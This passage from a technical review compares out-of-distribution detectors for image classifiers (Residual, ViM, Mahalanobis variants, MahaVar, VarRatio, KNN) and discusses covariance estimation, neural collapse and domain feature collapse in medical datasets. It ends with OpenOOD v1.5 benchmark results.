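The Residual score uses only the low-variance directions and measures how far a feature vector extends into them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, compute it as follows. They first move the origin of the feature space to a point $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the head's weight matrix, so that the logits become $W(h-o)$ with no added constant. They then find the principal directions of the shifted training features and keep the top $D$. The matrix $R$ contains the remaining $d-D$ directions as columns, and the score is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies along them:

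$$S_{\text{Res}} = \lVert R^{\top}(h-o)\rVert.$$

They set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others they tested. For networks with fewer features than classes, they suggest a value between one third and two thirds of the number of features. Residual uses no class labels. It also doesn't divide by the variance, so all the remaining directions count equally.

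ViM's virtual logit is this residual multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, and its OOD score is the softmax probability of the virtual class. The constant puts the residual on the same scale as the real logits:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c \ell_c(x_i)}{\sum_i S_{\text{Res}}(x_i)},$$

where the sums run over training images $x_i$. Ranking images by the virtual class's probability is equivalent to ranking them by

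$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \alpha\, S_{\text{Res}} + S_{\text{energy}}.$$

Wang and colleagues built ViM from Residual and energy because the two scores fail on different images. With a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, Residual had an AUROC of 97.66% on pictures of textures but 76.76% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. Energy had 81.09% and 84.47%, and ViM had 98.92% and 89.30%.

The two-dimensional example shows that a sum of scores can miss inputs that one of those scores detects on its own. The thresholds below accept about 99% of ID images, and scores above them are in bold. KNN is left out because its score depends on the individual training images.

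| Detector | Ordinary image at (4, 0.2) | Image at (3, 1) | Image at (0, 0) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −1.000 | −1.000 | **−0.500** | −0.983 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.0 | **25.0** | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.6 | −0.9 | **9.0** | 5.6 |
| Residual, $D=1$ | 0.2 | **1.0** | 0.0 | 0.52 |
| ViM, $D=1$ | −0.7 | **47.4** | −0.7 | 21 |

Energy alone would flag the image at (0, 0), but ViM does not. Here $\alpha$ is about 56, which greatly magnifies the normal variation of the residual. This image's residual is zero, which cancels the effect of its small logits. The problem should be milder in a real network with hundreds of residual directions, because the length of a vector with many independent components varies less relative to its average.

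The detectors also differ in what they must store. The sizes below are for a network with 2,048 features, trained on 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each:

| Detector | What it stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | class means, one inverse covariance | 6.2 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus an overall mean and inverse covariance | 10.4 million |
| KNN | all training features, or a sample | 2 billion, or 20 million for 1% |
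| Residual | the origin and the residual directions | 2.1 million |
| ViM | the same, plus $\alpha$ | 2.1 million |

### Too few images for the covariance

Medical datasets are often small, which makes step 4 of the Mahalanobis procedure difficult. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 training images in two classes and a network with 2,048 features. Subtracting the class means leaves 2,000 vectors that span at most 1,998 dimensions. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 50 directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

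A few more images make the inverse possible but not reliable. With 4,096 images and a true variance of 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts estimated variances between about 0.09 and 2.9. The directions that happened to vary least in the training set then get more than ten times their proper weight. New ID images also get inflated distances. The average squared distance to the class mean is exactly 2,048 for the training images, but its expected value is about twice that for new ID images. A threshold set on the training images would reject nearly every new ID image, so the threshold should come from held-out ID images.

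The shared covariance is a partial remedy. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) points out that pooling all classes multiplies the number of images available for the estimate. If there are still too few images, there are three common options.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** keeps only the directions with the highest variance. Ahuja and colleagues kept enough of them to explain 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions and made the covariance much easier to invert. But in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, the discarded directions carried the signal. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate explains 99.6% of the overall variance, so the same rule would delete the second coordinate and make the image at (3, 1) undetectable. PCA does not always hurt detection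 this much. Ahuja and colleagues still detected house numbers with an AUROC of 90.0% after PCA, using the last of the three layers they tested in a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

**Shrinkage** mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}\,I, \qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

This raises the smallest variances above zero, so the inverse always exists and no direction gets an extreme weight. It also makes the distance less sensitive to deviations along directions that really do have low variance. With $\rho = 0.1$, the squared distance of the image at (3, 1) falls from 25 to 11.4.

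**The pseudo-inverse** inverts the nonzero variances and gives directions with zero variance a weight of zero. A detector that uses it therefore cannot detect deviations along directions in which the training images did not vary, although such deviations should be especially suspicious. Very small nonzero variances still produce very large weights unless the user sets a cut-off.

Of these three, shrinkage seems the safest starting point for small datasets, because it keeps every direction. KNN and Residual need no inverse, which Sun and colleagues list among the advantages of KNN. ViM, however, fails when there are no more than $D$ training images, because they all lie within the principal directions. Their residuals are then zero, and the formula for $\alpha$ divides by zero.

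### Varying feature lengths

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) asked why the Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. They tested the score on NINCO, a set of images from outside the ImageNet classes, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images. The score wrongly accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images with a SwinV2 network, but only 31.3% with a vision transformer that classified less accurately.

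They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a space with about a thousand dimensions, their squared lengths would all be close to $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. Images with longer features got higher Mahalanobis scores, whether they were ID or OOD, so the score tended to mistake OOD images with short features for ID ones. Plain black or single-colour images often have short features, and the score failed on 10 of 17 simple tests with synthetic images of this sort.

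Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. On the SwinV2 network, the share of accepted NINCO images fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the detector passed all 17 simple tests. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the share of accepted OOD images fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. It rose for only three networks, two of which already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts.

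Normalization discards feature length, which can help separate ID from OOD images. Sun and colleagues observed that ID images had longer features than OOD images in their network. Müller and Hein found that this difference does not hold across networks in general, which supports normalizing by default. Normalization takes one line of code, so it is easy to compute both versions and check on held-out ID images whether the score rises with feature length.

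### Clusters that are not Gaussian

Even after normalization, Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance only approximate the features. Sun and colleagues applied a standard test of normality to the features of each class, and every class failed. With thousands of images, such a test can reject normality because of a small and harmless deviation, so the result alone is weak evidence about detection. Ahuja and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two outputs, which formed two clusters of clearly different shapes.

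With the last layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, replacing the shared covariance with a separate one for each class raised the AUROC on house numbers from 90.0% to 93.1%, and using a mixture of several Gaussians per class raised it to 94.2%. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs, separate covariances raised the AUROC from 79.8% to 80.8%, but mixtures lowered it to 78.2%. A more flexible model does not always detect better, and it has more parameters to estimate from the same images.

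Separate covariances also change the formula. A Gaussian's density depends on the determinant of its covariance, which is the same for all classes only if they share one. With separate matrices $\Sigma_c$, the score should be

$$\min_c\left[(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c) + \log\det\Sigma_c\right].$$

Anthony and Kamnitsas use a separate covariance for each class but omit the determinant term. A class with a wide spread then gives short distances to images far from its mean, and the score does not correct for the class's lower density. Separate covariances also need many images per class. The smallest class in their ultrasound set has 126 images, about 113 of them for training, so its covariance is singular for any layer with more than 112 channels.

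*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes another way to relax the Gaussian model, which is to adjust the covariance for each new image. With a ResNet-18, this adjustment raised the average near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 68.78% to 79.83%. These results suggest that the Gaussian model is useful but that its errors reduce detection accuracy most on OOD images that resemble the training data.

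### Using the distances to all classes

The Mahalanobis score keeps the smallest class distance and ignores the rest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found a pattern in the others. An ID image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its class distances have a high variance. For an OOD image, the nearest class stands out less and the variance is lower. Their score subtracts this variance, multiplied by a constant:

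$$S_{\text{MahaVar}} = \min_c d_c(h) - \alpha\operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[d_c(h)\right].$$

They compute the distances from unit-length features, as in Mahalanobis++. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in ViM.

The theoretical argument starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around the class mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. In the extreme case, an ID image lies exactly on its class mean, at a squared distance of 0 from one class and $K^2$ from the other $C-1$. The variance of its class distances is then

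$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2},$$

while an image equally far from all classes has a variance of zero. This arrangement requires at least $C-1$ dimensions. One of the networks that Kim and Yoon tested on ImageNet had only 768 features for 1,000 classes, and there the variance term raised the AUROC by only 0.30 points, compared with about 1.2 points for each of the other two.

The variance is a poor detector by itself, with an average AUROC of 59.91% on ImageNet. It is useful only as a correction, and $\alpha$ has to be small. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and Kim and Yoon chose them with the help of an OOD validation set. Lee and Kang point out that such values do not carry over to differently scaled features. If a different estimate of the covariance doubles all the distances, the squared distances grow by a factor of 4 but their variance grows by a factor of 16, so the same $\alpha$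 gives the variance four times as much influence. Their alternative, VarRatio, has no constant:

$$S_{\text{VarRatio}} = \log\min_c d_c(h) - \log\operatorname{Var}_c\!\left[d_c(h)\right].$$

Rescaling the distances adds the same number to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. VarRatio had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

With two classes, the variance of the squared distances is the square of half their difference. That difference is a linear function of the features, like the gap between two logits, and in the two-dimensional example the variance equals the square of the logit gap. MahaVar therefore adds back, without using the head, the information that let MSP flag the image at (0, 0). With $\alpha = 0.01$ and no normalization, the image at (3, 1) scores 21.8 and the image at (0, 0) scores 9, both above a threshold of about 7.2 that accepts 99% of ID images.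 MahaVar is the only detector considered here that flags both images, but the example was built to make the two kinds of signal easy to separate. Kim and Yoon tested MahaVar with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, and Lee and Kang tested VarRatio with 100 and 1,000, so neither result shows whether the variance term helps a two-class medical classifier.

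## What low data variance does to the features

The suggestion that low variance helps feature-based detectors on medical images is based on a comparison of pixel values by Gutbrod and colleagues. The average standard deviation in pixel intensity was 0.148 for the stained-tissue images and 0.149 for the surgical ones, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. They wrote that this difference and the small number of classes "may result in more cohesive and less fragmented feature spaces". They did not test this idea, measure how far the features spread, or give a pixel figure for the brain scans, and they left the precise reasons to further research.

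### Three quantities called variance

The proposed explanation starts with pixels and ends with features, and "variance" can mean at least three things along the way.

Gutbrod and colleagues measured pixel spread, which depends heavily on contrast and is a poor measure of variety. A thousand copies of one high-contrast photograph have a larger pixel spread than faint photographs of a thousand different objects, despite having no variety. Many training pipelines also divide the pixel values by the training set's own standard deviation, which removes differences in overall contrast between training sets before the images reach the network.

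**Within-class variance** is the spread of the features around their own class mean. Its absolute size means little, because a network can double all its features and halve the weights of its head without changing any prediction. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues therefore express it as a share of the total variance:

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}.$$

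Here $\Sigma$ is again the covariance around the class means, $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance around the overall mean, and the trace sums the variances in all directions. If $w$ is close to zero, almost all the variation in the features is between classes.

**Effective rank** is a count of the directions that the features occupy. If $q_j$ is the share of the total variance along the $j$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma_0$, the effective rank is

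$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big).$$

Five directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 5. If one direction has 90% of the variance and nine others share the remaining 10% equally, the effective rank is 1.7.

One of these quantities can be high while another is low in the same network. Yang and colleagues trained a yoga-pose classifier with a within-class share of 65% and an effective rank of 4.5, so its features varied a lot within classes but along very few directions. Detection can still work when the effective rank is low. The two-dimensional example used for the Mahalanobis score has an effective rank of 1.03, yet the score flagged the image at (3, 1) because of its position along the direction with almost no variance.

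### Why a smaller spread could help

A one-dimensional model shows how the conjecture could be right. Suppose that along one direction the ID features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, while the OOD features have the same standard deviation and mean $d$. A detector uses the position along this direction as its score. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so

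$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d=1$ and $s=1$ the AUROC is 76%. Halving $s$ raises it to 92%.

However, $d$ may not stay at 1. The same network computes the features of ID and OOD images, so whatever makes the ID features more compact could also pull the OOD features closer. If $d$ and $s$ both halve, the AUROC is still 76%. If $s$ halves but $d$ falls to a quarter, the AUROC drops to 64%. Pixel and feature statistics of the training images cannot show whether $d$ changes, because they contain no information about it.

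*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that would strongly support the conjecture if the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores stayed above a fixed value as the standard deviation of the ID scores shrank. The proof assumes this, but the objection disputes it. The paper standardises a distance score using its mean and standard deviation on ID images and puts the threshold halfway to the mean OOD score. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of ID images above the threshold is at most $4s^2/\Delta^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ID scores and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two mean scores. Under the paper's assumption, this bound goes to zero as $s$ does.

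### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, the late-training pattern behind the MahaVar score, can make features extremely compact during ordinary training. The features of each class gather at their mean, and the weight vectors in the classifier head line up with the class means. With $C$ classes of equal size, complete collapse gives a within-class share of zero and an effective rank of $C-1$.

This describes training images only. An OOD image's features might fall between or outside the class means, which would make the image very easy to detect because ID features have almost no spread. But if they fall exactly on a class mean, no detector based on this layer could flag the image.

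Kim and Yoon derived a condition for the favourable case. Suppose that the centred class means all have length $R$ and that every ID feature vector lies within $\epsilon$ of its class mean. An OOD image is then certain to have less variable class distances than any ID image if the inner product of its features with every class mean is smaller in absolute value than

$$\frac{R(R-\epsilon)}{\sqrt{C-1}}.$$

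With $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this limit is 0.9 for two classes, 0.3 for ten and 0.03 for a thousand. An ID image has an inner product of at least 0.9 with its own class mean. The OOD features therefore must not point too strongly towards any class, which training on ID images cannot guarantee. The robotic instruments whose features lay near the Grasper cluster probably violated this condition.

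### Why training on one domain could remove the signal

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues argue that the unfavourable case is normal for single-domain data. In a dataset of stained tissue, every image looks like stained tissue, so that look doesn't help distinguish the classes, and training doesn't encourage the network to represent it. But a detector would need that information to recognise a chest X-ray or a photograph of a truck as out-of-distribution. In ImageNet, by contrast, background and texture differ between classes and help with classification, so training encourages the network to represent them.

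Their theorem makes this precise with mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. They split an image $x$ into a domain part $x_d$ and a class part $x_y$, and assume that training minimises

$$I(x;h) - \beta\, I(h;y),$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $y$ is the class and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term penalises features that carry a lot of information about the image, and the second rewards information about the class. The proof has three steps:

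1. The features must keep all the information about the class. This makes $I(h;y)$ the same for every permitted choice of features, so only the first term matters.
2. The image fully determines the features, so $I(x;h)$ equals their entropy, $H(h)$. The best features are those with the lowest entropy.
3. Because $x_d$ is independent of $x_y$, any information about $x_d$ would either raise the entropy or replace necessary information about the class. The best features therefore have $I(x_d;h)=0$.

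The theorem's assumptions are strong. Independence fails if, for example, a laboratory stains one type of tissue more darkly than another, because the stain then helps predict the class. The theorem also requires full compression, meaning that training reaches the minimum of this objective. The usual cross-entropy loss has no term that penalises information about the image, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not happen in practice.

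Another gap between the theorem and OOD detection is that mutual information depends on the distribution of the images, which here is the training data. Suppose a network trains only on grey images but would react strongly to colour. Its features carry no information about colour on the training data, because colour never varies there. But a red image would get very different features, so a detector could easily flag it.

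Yang and colleagues (2026) partly close this gap with a linear model whose loss includes a penalty on large weights. Any weight on a direction that doesn't help predict the class only increases the penalty, so it is zero at the optimum. Shifting any input along that direction, including an OOD input, then leaves its features unchanged. This argument covers only linear models. The ResNet-50 networks in their experiments started from ImageNet weights, which already respond to many kinds of visual difference, and training does not necessarily erase all of these responses.

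For partial compression, Yang and colleagues (2025) use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for any guess based on limited information. Suppose half the test images are ID and half are OOD. If the features carry 0.1 bits of information about which group an image belongs to, every detector that uses them must misclassify at least 32% of the images. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%. Accurate detection therefore proves that the features contain information about the domain. A detector may fail to use information that is there, so poor detection does not prove that the information is missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not measure the mutual information directly.

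### Bounds for distance scores and logit scores

The 2026 paper turns from information to geometry. It divides each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace, which contains the directions that separate the classes, and a remainder outside it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between ID and OOD features inside the class subspace, and let the remainder have an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ for both groups. Yang and colleagues then bound the distance $D$ between the ID and OOD score distributions, which is the average amount by which one would have to move the scores of one group to match those of the other:

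$$D_{\text{KNN}} \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2, \qquad D_{\text{logit}} \le \lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon + L\,\eta\,\tau.$$

The first bound is for KNN and the second for energy and MSP. $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the head can stretch a vector, and $\eta$ is the corresponding factor for vectors outside the class subspace. The constant $L$ is at most 1 for energy and at most 2 for MSP. Both bounds are small if OOD features resemble ID features inside the class subspace and features have only small components outside it.

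The last term of the KNN bound should be proportional to $\tau$, not $\tau^2$, which applies to squared distances. Suppose every ID feature vector lies on its class mean, and every OOD vector lies 0.1 away from a class mean, in a direction outside the class subspace. The KNN scores are then 0 for ID images and 0.1 for OOD images, so the distributions differ by 0.1, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.04.

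The same example has an AUROC of 100% because every OOD image scores higher than every ID image. Detection can therefore be perfect even when the difference between the two score distributions is small, if the scores within each group vary even less. Yang and colleagues describe their bounds as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that the bounds are tight.

The corrected bounds still suggest why distance scores should lose less than logit scores. A deviation of length $\tau$ outside the class subspace can change the KNN score by $\tau$ but the logits by at most $\eta\tau$. As the head lines up with the class means, $\eta$ approaches zero, and so does the effect of such deviations on the logits.

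The Mahalanobis score should do even better, because it divides by the variance. Yang and colleagues' argument that it also fails applies to a version that adds a constant $\kappa$ to every variance (a form of shrinkage). A deviation of length $a$ then adds at most $a^2/\kappa$ to the score, which is negligible if $a$ is small compared with $\sqrt{\kappa}$. Without that constant, the score fails only if the OOD deviation shrinks at least as fast as the ID spread.

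### Results on eight single-domain datasets

To test these predictions, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets. For each of five random splits, they held out about a third of each dataset's classes as in-domain OOD data. The out-of-domain data included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, small photographs of objects and chest X-rays. FPR@95 again measures errors on ID images.

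| Detector | FPR@95, out-of-domain | FPR@95, in-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 70.12% |
| KNN | 34.98% | 70.28% |
| MSP | 51.31% | 73.01% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 73.92% |
| Mahalanobis on frozen DINOv2 features | 1.09% | 81.21% |

The last row comes from DINOv2 without training on the task. It shows that the out-of-domain task is easy with suitable features, since digits and house numbers look nothing like satellite pictures or tissue. The ordinary networks did far worse with every detector Yang and colleagues used.

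Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the same datasets gives a more controlled comparison because the architecture and starting weights are the same. The FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis score rose from 1.09% to 22.30% on out-of-domain data and fell from 81.21% to 68.30% on in-domain data. Training on a single domain therefore removed useful information about other domains and added some information about the classes.

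Both families of detectors lose signal when data variance is low, but the distance scores lose less. Their advantage is mostly on out-of-domain inputs, where Mahalanobis was almost 26 points better than MSP. On unseen classes from the same domain, it was only 3 points better, and its AUROC was slightly lower than MSP's (72.35% against 73.02%).

Results on individual datasets also rule out complete collapse. On Tissue, a set of kidney-tissue images, Mahalanobis had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 3.65%, compared with 76.65% for MSP on the same network. By Fano's inequality, the features must have contained a lot of information about the domain that was not available from the probabilities. Yang and colleagues also measured the part of the feature vector outside the class subspace. On the six datasets with the most collapsed features, this part was longer on average for OOD images than for ID images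 in 28 of 30 splits.

| Training data | Classes | Within-class share | Effective rank | Out-of-domain: Mahalanobis | Out-of-domain: MSP | In-domain: Mahalanobis | In-domain: MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue) | 6 | 0.9% | 5.2 | 12.67% | 53.01% | 40.56% | 59.05% |
| Tissue (kidney) | 5 | 7.2% | 5.3 | 3.65% | 76.65% | 91.28% | 84.23% |
| EuroSAT | 7 | 6.5% | 8.1 | 13.69% | 49.82% | 51.37% | 41.32% |
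| Fashion | 7 | 2.8% | 6.2 | 6.34% | 19.74% | 75.48% | 75.61% |
| Food | 67 | 2.0% | 65.3 | 52.22% | 63.69% | 76.75% | 74.86% |
| Garbage | 6 | 77.2% | 79.0 | 14.49% | 34.74% | 57.54% | 73.11% |
| Rock | 5 | 89.5% | 307.9 | 46.54% | 71.28% | 83.47% | 85.25% |
| Yoga | 4 | 65.1% | 4.5 | 30.17% | 34.76% | 70.71% | 76.02% |

The last four columns show FPR@95. Their averages are up to about three points lower than the overall figures that Yang and colleagues give.

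Mahalanobis was better than MSP on all eight datasets for out-of-domain inputs. For in-domain inputs, MSP was better by 10 points on EuroSAT and 7 on Tissue, and slightly better on Food. One possible reason for the EuroSAT result is that an unseen type of land use differs from the known types in the same ways that they differ from each other, such as colour and the presence of buildings. The classification head uses those feature directions, while a distance score adds noise from many others. The EuroSAT result is uncertain, though, because the Mahalanobis figure had a standard deviation of 18 points across the splits.

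These figures also allow a rough test of the variance conjecture. Yang and colleagues describe the first four datasets as sensor-homogeneous, meaning that one type of instrument or one standard style produced all the images. The other four contain photographs of one subject taken under varied conditions. Averages over each group of four are as follows:

| Group | Out-of-domain: Mahalanobis | Out-of-domain: MSP | In-domain: Mahalanobis | In-domain: MSP |
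|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-homogeneous | 9.1% | 49.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Varied photographs | 35.9% | 51.1% | 72.1% | 77.3% |

MSP was about equally poor on out-of-domain inputs in both groups, while Mahalanobis was much better on the uniform images, as the conjecture predicts. For unseen classes in the same domain, however, Mahalanobis had no real advantage on uniform images.

Feature compactness does not explain the pattern well. The Food and Colon networks had about equally compact features, with within-class shares of 2.0% and 0.9%, but Mahalanobis had an FPR@95 of 52.22% on Food and 12.67% on Colon. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between the within-class share and Mahalanobis's lead over MSP on out-of-domain inputs is only about −0.1.

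Other differences between the two groups may matter more. Much of the out-of-domain data is photographs, which look more like pictures of food or yoga than like microscope images. The Rock network had 2,048 features but only 1,245 training images, too few for an invertible covariance matrix. A direct test would have to vary how uniform the training images are while keeping the classes, the number of images and the OOD data the same, and none of these experiments did that.

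The earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025) on eleven datasets showed the same general pattern. Averaged over the ten datasets other than Rock, a ResNet-50 had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 16.2% with Mahalanobis and 38.9% with MSP. The in-domain figures were 59.9% and 61.8%. Results varied widely between OOD sources. For the Colon classifier, MSP had a much lower FPR@95 than Mahalanobis on chest X-rays (3.3% versus 16.7%), but a much higher one on textures (96.1% versus 13.2%).

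### Keeping the missing information

Frozen DINOv2 features cannot replace the classifier's own features when unseen classes may occur. On the in-domain part of Colon, the Mahalanobis score on these features had an FPR@95 of 100% and an AUROC of 28.55%, so it usually ranked unseen tissue types as more typical than known ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the frozen features containing no information about tissue type. That seems too strong, because features with no such information should give an AUROC near 50%, and KNN on the same frozen network had an AUROC of 73.0% in the 2025 experiments.

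Domain filtering combines the two networks. Yang and colleagues (2025) first compute the KNN distance in the frozen DINOv2 features and reject an image if it is farther than 99% of the training images. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector that uses the trained classifier. With a ResNet-50 and KNN as the second detector, the filter reduced the average out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.8% to 2.5%. The in-domain figure barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. With Mahalanobis as the second detector, the out-of-domain figure fell less, from 16.2% to 11.8%.

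The filter rejects at least about 1% of ID images by design, and it requires a second network at inference. It also depends on a training set with few outliers. The Rock dataset includes close-ups of stone, rock formations in the landscape and what seems to be a marble countertop, which raised the distance threshold to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for Colon. The filter combined with KNN still had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 52.5% on Rock. Letting only 98% of the training images pass the filter lowered this to 27.9%.

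Teacher-guided training, from the 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues, instead changes how the classifier learns. It takes the DINOv2 features of each training image and removes the directions that separate the class means. The remainder reflects differences in style and image conditions. During training, a small extra network has to predict this remainder from the classifier's own features, so the classifier can no longer discard that information without a cost. The full loss is

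$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\left(1 - \cos(\hat{u}, u)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $u$ is the remainder, $\hat{u}$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. After training, both DINOv2 and the extra network are discarded, so inference costs nothing extra.

| Detector on ResNet-50 | Out-of-domain, ordinary training | Out-of-domain, teacher-guided | In-domain, ordinary training | In-domain, teacher-guided |
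|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| KNN | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| MSP | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |

Both families improved, which supports the idea that ordinary training had removed information useful to both. Effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, and larger increases mostly went with larger improvements in the out-of-domain Mahalanobis results. Yoga was an exception. Its effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but Mahalanobis's FPR@95 worsened from 30.17% to 31.69%, and classification accuracy fell by about four points. More feature directions therefore help only if OOD images differ along them.

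Teacher-guided training helped much less when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2. The out-of-domain FPR@95 of Mahalanobis fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher provided little new information because it and the classifier started from the same weights.

### Does making features more compact help?

Training that makes each class's features more compact does not always improve detection. Supervised contrastive learning moves images of the same class closer together and images of different classes apart. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues (2026), it worsened the out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.55% to 32.02% for Mahalanobis and from 34.98% to 44.39% for KNN. For in-domain inputs, it improved KNN from 70.28% to 64.68% but worsened Mahalanobis from 70.12% to 80.76%. Compactness may not be the cause. In the 2025 version of this comparison, the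 contrastive networks started from scratch while the ordinary ones started from ImageNet weights, so the contrastive networks may have done worse because they had learned from fewer kinds of image.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested compactness more directly with center loss, a training term that penalises the distance between each feature vector and its class mean. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding center loss lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%, although classification accuracy rose slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%. The AUROC fell on house numbers and unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, and marginally on random noise. Ray suggests that very tight clusters may distort the covariance or make it harder to detect images whose features fall between the clusters.

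This is weak evidence against compactness. The comparison used one random seed, and the 1.17-point difference is not much larger than the 0.85-point standard deviation that Ray found across five seeds for the version with center loss. The detector was also a small network that combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores and had already been trained on other house numbers and noise images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of compactness on the Mahalanobis score.

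Peng and colleagues change the detector rather than the compact features. They argue that after neural collapse, the large differences between classes dominate ordinary KNN distances and hide small deviations in the other directions. Their method, D-KNN, separates the main directions of the training features from the rest, computes a KNN distance in each part, and divides each distance by its standard deviation on ID images before adding them. This gives small deviations more weight, much as the Mahalanobis score does.

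With a network trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN lowered the FPR@95 on handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. The features therefore still contained the signal needed to detect the digits, but ordinary KNN used it poorly. The logits contained it too, since energy had an FPR@95 of 0.01% on the same digits. Mahalanobis also gives low-variance directions more weight, yet its FPR@95 was 100%, so rescaling alone cannot explain the improvement. D-KNN and KNN both divide feature vectors by their length, while the standard Mahalanobis score does not, and variation in feature length could explain its failure. D-KNN also helped much less on ImageNet, where it lowered the average FPR@95 from 57.1% to 54.6% but raised it on textures from 11.9% to 15.9%.

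## What natural-image benchmarks show

If few classes and low variance explain why feature-based detectors do well on medical images, probability-based detectors should do better on natural images, which vary widely and often belong to hundreds of classes. Benchmarks only partly support this prediction, and they support it less now than in 2023.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues tested post-hoc detectors on four sets of training data:

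| Training data | Classes | Network | Accuracy | Near-OOD data | Far-OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 95.06% | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-18 | 77.25% | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | same as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | ResNet-18 | 86.37% | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
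| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 76.18% | SSB-hard, NINCO | same as for ImageNet-200 |

ImageNet-200 uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet, and OpenImage-O contains varied web photographs. The team removed images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, 1,203 from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes. They tuned the detectors' constants on OOD images held out from the test, and averaged results over three training runs for every benchmark except ImageNet-1K, where they used one existing network.

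The AUROCs, in percent, were as follows:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | **83.34** | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | **80.91** | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 58.69 | 69.39 | 61.93 | 74.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
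| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 80.15 | **82.92** | 82.57 | 88.06 | **76.99** | 86.38 |
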